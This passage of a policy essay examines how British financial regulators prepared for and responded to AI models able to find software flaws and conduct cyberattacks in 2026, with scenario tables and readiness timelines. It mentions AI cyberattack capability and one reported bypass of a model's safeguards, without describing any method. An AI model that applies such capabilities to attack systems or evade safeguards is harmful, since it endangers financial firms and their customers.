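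Other countries reacted similarly. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. In the EU, the European Systemic Risk Board issued a formal warning about how financial firms deal with software flaws. Suppliers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, and financial firms mostly wait for the fix. ESRB (2026) said this works while flaws are rare but may become insufficient as AI finds many more.

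### Scenarios for a different shock

Before April, the British authorities' thinking about AI was mostly about its effects on markets. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on regulators to run AI stress tests and suggested starting with AI-driven market shocks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied on 1 April, six days before Anthropic's announcement.

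Breeden (2026) told the committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was already using scenarios to examine what AI investment and adoption might do to the economy and financial markets. The Bank was also planning to simulate AI trading agents that might all sell at once. She wrote one sentence about future cyberattack tests, saying that the Bank was "working to incorporate AI scenarios" into them. By the time the committee published her letter on 16 April, as Bruce reported for Reuters, Mythos had made cyberattack testing the most urgent subject in it.

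The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had listed cyberattacks among four AI risks in 2025. But listing a risk does not settle how to respond on the first day. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) cover a February meeting of a group of AI experts that the Bank co-chairs. Members discussed dependence on a few AI suppliers, autonomous software and the spread of market shocks. They also mentioned war games, as a way to study how AI systems in finance might behave under stress. The minutes record no discussion of outsiders using AI to break into computer systems.

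CMORG's scenarios are the best candidate for scenario planning that prepared organisations for the jump. Its AI taskforce had published two "severe but plausible" scenarios in which attackers used new AI technology, and it wanted firms to test themselves against them. However, Breeden didn't report how many firms had used the scenarios or what those firms had changed. In its April statement, as Reuters reported it, the group referred firms to recent industry guidance instead.

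The Bank of England and its critics in Parliament both concentrated on AI in financial markets, but the first big shock came through software security. Britain made a similar mistake in Exercise Cygnus, when it rehearsed for an influenza pandemic and then faced a coronavirus.

### From "prepared" to doubtful

On 22 April, the Bank and the banking association UK Finance, which jointly chair CMORG, said the industry was "prepared for these developments and emerging cyber risks more broadly", but that firms would need to keep strengthening their defences (James, 2026). Eight days earlier, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had said that regulators must quickly work out what the model meant (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026).

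The claim had some basis, because Britain's operational resilience rules assume that disruption will happen. They require financial firms to keep important services running, or restore them, in a "severe but plausible" scenario. The rules are useful whatever the cause of disruption, so they still applied when it was an AI model nobody had planned for. The joint statement of 15 May relied on this framework. *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (Muvija M and Abdulla, 2026) reports the authorities' warning that AI models already exceeded a skilled practitioner in cyberattacks, at greater speed and lower cost. The recommended steps concerned familiar matters such as governance, suppliers and recovery.

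CMORG was more specific in its June guidance, warning that firms might have to fix flaws within days instead of weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The guidance also compiled advice that the industry and public bodies had already published (Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026)).

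However, a weakness of general rules is that someone still has to decide how severe the test should be. In his letter to the Treasury Committee of 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote that AI "raises the bar" for what counts as severe but plausible. He said the Bank was considering whether firms' current recovery standard was still adequate. One option was to require some firms to be able to rebuild their systems from empty machines in an isolated environment. Another was a stand-in facility to provide a minimum level of service, much like the invented bank's stripped-down backup system.

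The two statements came 78 days apart, and some of the change between them reflects new evidence. The AI Security Institute first found that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, but Epoch AI reports that the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also shown a large advance, so Anthropic no longer had the only such model. But old software and shared suppliers, two of the Bank's main worries in July, were already known problems in April. The April statement, as reported, included no figure for how fast firms could install fixes or restore a service. It is easier to defend if it meant that firms had plans and a place to meet than if it meant that they could respond in time.

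### Three scenarios after the event

In its July report, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee identified three uncertainties: how much further AI improves, how quickly attackers get access, and how quickly firms adapt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) combines them into three scenarios:

| | Best case | Middle case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI hacking ability** | No rapid gains | Improves, but can't reliably attack well-defended targets alone | Improves rapidly |
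| **Access for attackers** | Spreads slowly | Not specified | Spreads quickly |
| **Firms' defences** | Adapt fast enough | Strong at large firms, uneven elsewhere | Adapt too slowly |
| **Main danger** | Strain and outages from constant patching | Failure of a shared supplier hits many firms | A growing backlog of flaws leads to a system-wide attack |

Even in the best case, the fixes themselves can break things, a danger that is easy to miss. Suppose each software change has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage. A bank that makes 50 changes a month has about a 5% chance of at least one outage that month (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If AI finds enough flaws to require 500 changes, the chance rises to 39%, even if no one attacks. These figures are invented, but Mozilla did fix 423 Firefox bugs in one month, around 20 times its usual rate. The scenarios therefore gave firms a reason to invest in testing and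 recovery as well as in faster patching.

The worst case is less helpful because all three uncertainties turn out badly at once, as in the British government's Take-Off scenario. The Bank could have added a future in which AI improves rapidly but attackers get access slowly. Such a scenario would be close to what happened in spring 2026, and would show how much firms gain from restricted access and how much of that gain they waste by adapting slowly. The Bank also gives no probabilities and sets no threshold at which firms or regulators must act.

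The scenarios did influence the Bank's plans for cyber stress tests, or at least coincided with a change in them. Bailey wrote that the tests would probably need to put more weight on disruption at many firms at once and on failures that spread through shared technology. But he wrote that the Bank was still "working to incorporate" AI scenarios, the same words Breeden had used 99 days earlier. A week later, UK Finance (2026) reported that the Bank was considering such scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, two programmes in which security specialists attack a firm's systems with its permission.

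Britain had also left a relevant power unused. Under rules in place since late 2024, the Treasury can designate important technology suppliers as "critical third parties", which lets financial regulators oversee them. It had designated none by April, and Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". On 9 July, Bailey said he expected the first designations within days. The Treasury could have designated suppliers before the jump, because doing so doesn't require a forecast about AI.

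### Adding up the days

The readiness calculation starts on the date when someone who would misuse an AI capability can get it. Nobody knows that date for Mythos Preview, and because the release was restricted, it may have come long after the announcement on 7 April. Counting from the announcement instead shows how much of the warning time the British authorities used.

| Stage | Evidence | Days since announcement |
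|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Bailey dates the news to Friday 10 April | 3 |
| **Decision** | Authorities tell firms to act on 15 May | 38 |
| **Mobilisation** | Still incomplete on 9 July | More than 93 |
| **Possible start of wide access** | Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to eight months, according to the Bank | 122 to 244 |

Organisations detected the jump quickly because Anthropic announced the capability itself, which a secretive developer or a hostile government would not have done. Deciding how to respond took longer, although some firms surely acted before anyone told them to. JPMorganChase, for example, had the model from the start. Mobilisation can't be given an end date, because regulators haven't published how quickly firms can now install fixes or recover.

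The delay could matter for the invented bank. Without preparation, it needs 75 days, 60 of them to mobilise. If it had started on 7 April, it would have finished on 21 June, well before 7 August, the earliest estimated date for a comparable open-weight model. If it had waited for CMORG's June guidance and then mobilised at once, it would have finished on 3 August, four days before that date. If it had waited for Bailey's letter, it would have finished on 7 September, a month late on the short estimate but still in time on the long one.

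The Bank's range was probably about right, since Epoch AI's researchers estimated in October that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Firms therefore had some extra time, but any that relied on it had to use it over the summer.

### Why there was no disaster

By early December 2026, nobody had reported a systemic failure in finance caused by an AI-enabled attack. Banks and regulators would benefit from crediting their own preparation, but there are other explanations.

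Restricted access probably explains much of the quiet in the first months. Bailey wrote in July that only trusted partners could use the most powerful versions, and that people seemed to have used them mainly for defence. The restriction was imperfect, though. Anthropic withdrew two successor models from all users on 12 June, after the US government came to believe that someone had bypassed one model's safeguards, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. By October, qualifying security professionals could apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

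Restricted access to Mythos Preview also can't explain why GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI replied that some of those tests used an early version of Mythos, and that others were too easy to show a difference between the two models. The models' limits are therefore a second likely reason that no catastrophe occurred. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Bailey cited evidence that the best models still struggled to operate reliably and covertly in realistic conditions. The models were also expensive to run at scale.

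Preparation clearly helped in places, because Anthropic's partners found and fixed flaws that attackers might otherwise have used. But by 22 May, Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and reported only 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the people who maintain it. Human experts check the most serious findings before Anthropic reports them, which avoids flooding volunteers with false alarms but takes time. In *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a later review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms said that AI was finding flaws faster than they could respond and that organisational readiness was the main challenge. This suggests that the sector was not prepared in April.

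Luck is the hardest explanation to rule out, because systemic failures are rare anyway. Suppose one normally happens every ten years on average, and the new models tripled the rate. The chance of none in the eight months from April to December would fall only from 94% to 82%. Someone who had thought the rate was equally likely to have tripled or stayed the same would lower their estimate of the chance that it tripled from 50% to 47%. Eight months without a systemic failure are therefore almost no evidence that the danger was exaggerated, or that the response worked. Attackers may also have broken into systems without anyone noticing yet.

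Restricted access and the models' limits seem to best explain what happened up to July, since Bailey could cite evidence for both. By the autumn, open-weight models had largely caught up with the closed models of the spring, so preparation and luck must account for more of what happened from then on.

### A comparison the Bank could make

No one can say from this case whether scenarios made any bank readier, because every bank faced the same jump at the same time and nobody has published a comparison. Comparing Britain with the United States wouldn't help much either, because they have different regulators and American officials had talked to Anthropic before the announcement.

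Project Glasswing provides a better comparison for judging the value of early access. About 50 organisations had the model in April, and Anthropic invited around 150 more in June. Researchers could compare how quickly the two groups fixed their software between April and June. Anthropic probably chose the most important organisations first, but it was willing to trust both groups.

The Bank could ask which firms had tested themselves against either of CMORG's two AI attack scenarios before 7 April, then compare how long those firms and the others took to install urgent fixes. Bailey wrote that information about individual firms is confidential, but the Bank could publish an average for each group.

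A comparison between firms that had used the scenarios and firms that had not would also need figures from before the announcement. Suppose that the scenario users took 12 days on average to install a fix in March and 6 days in June, while the others went from 20 days to 15. In June, the scenario users would look nine days faster, but they had already been eight days faster in March.
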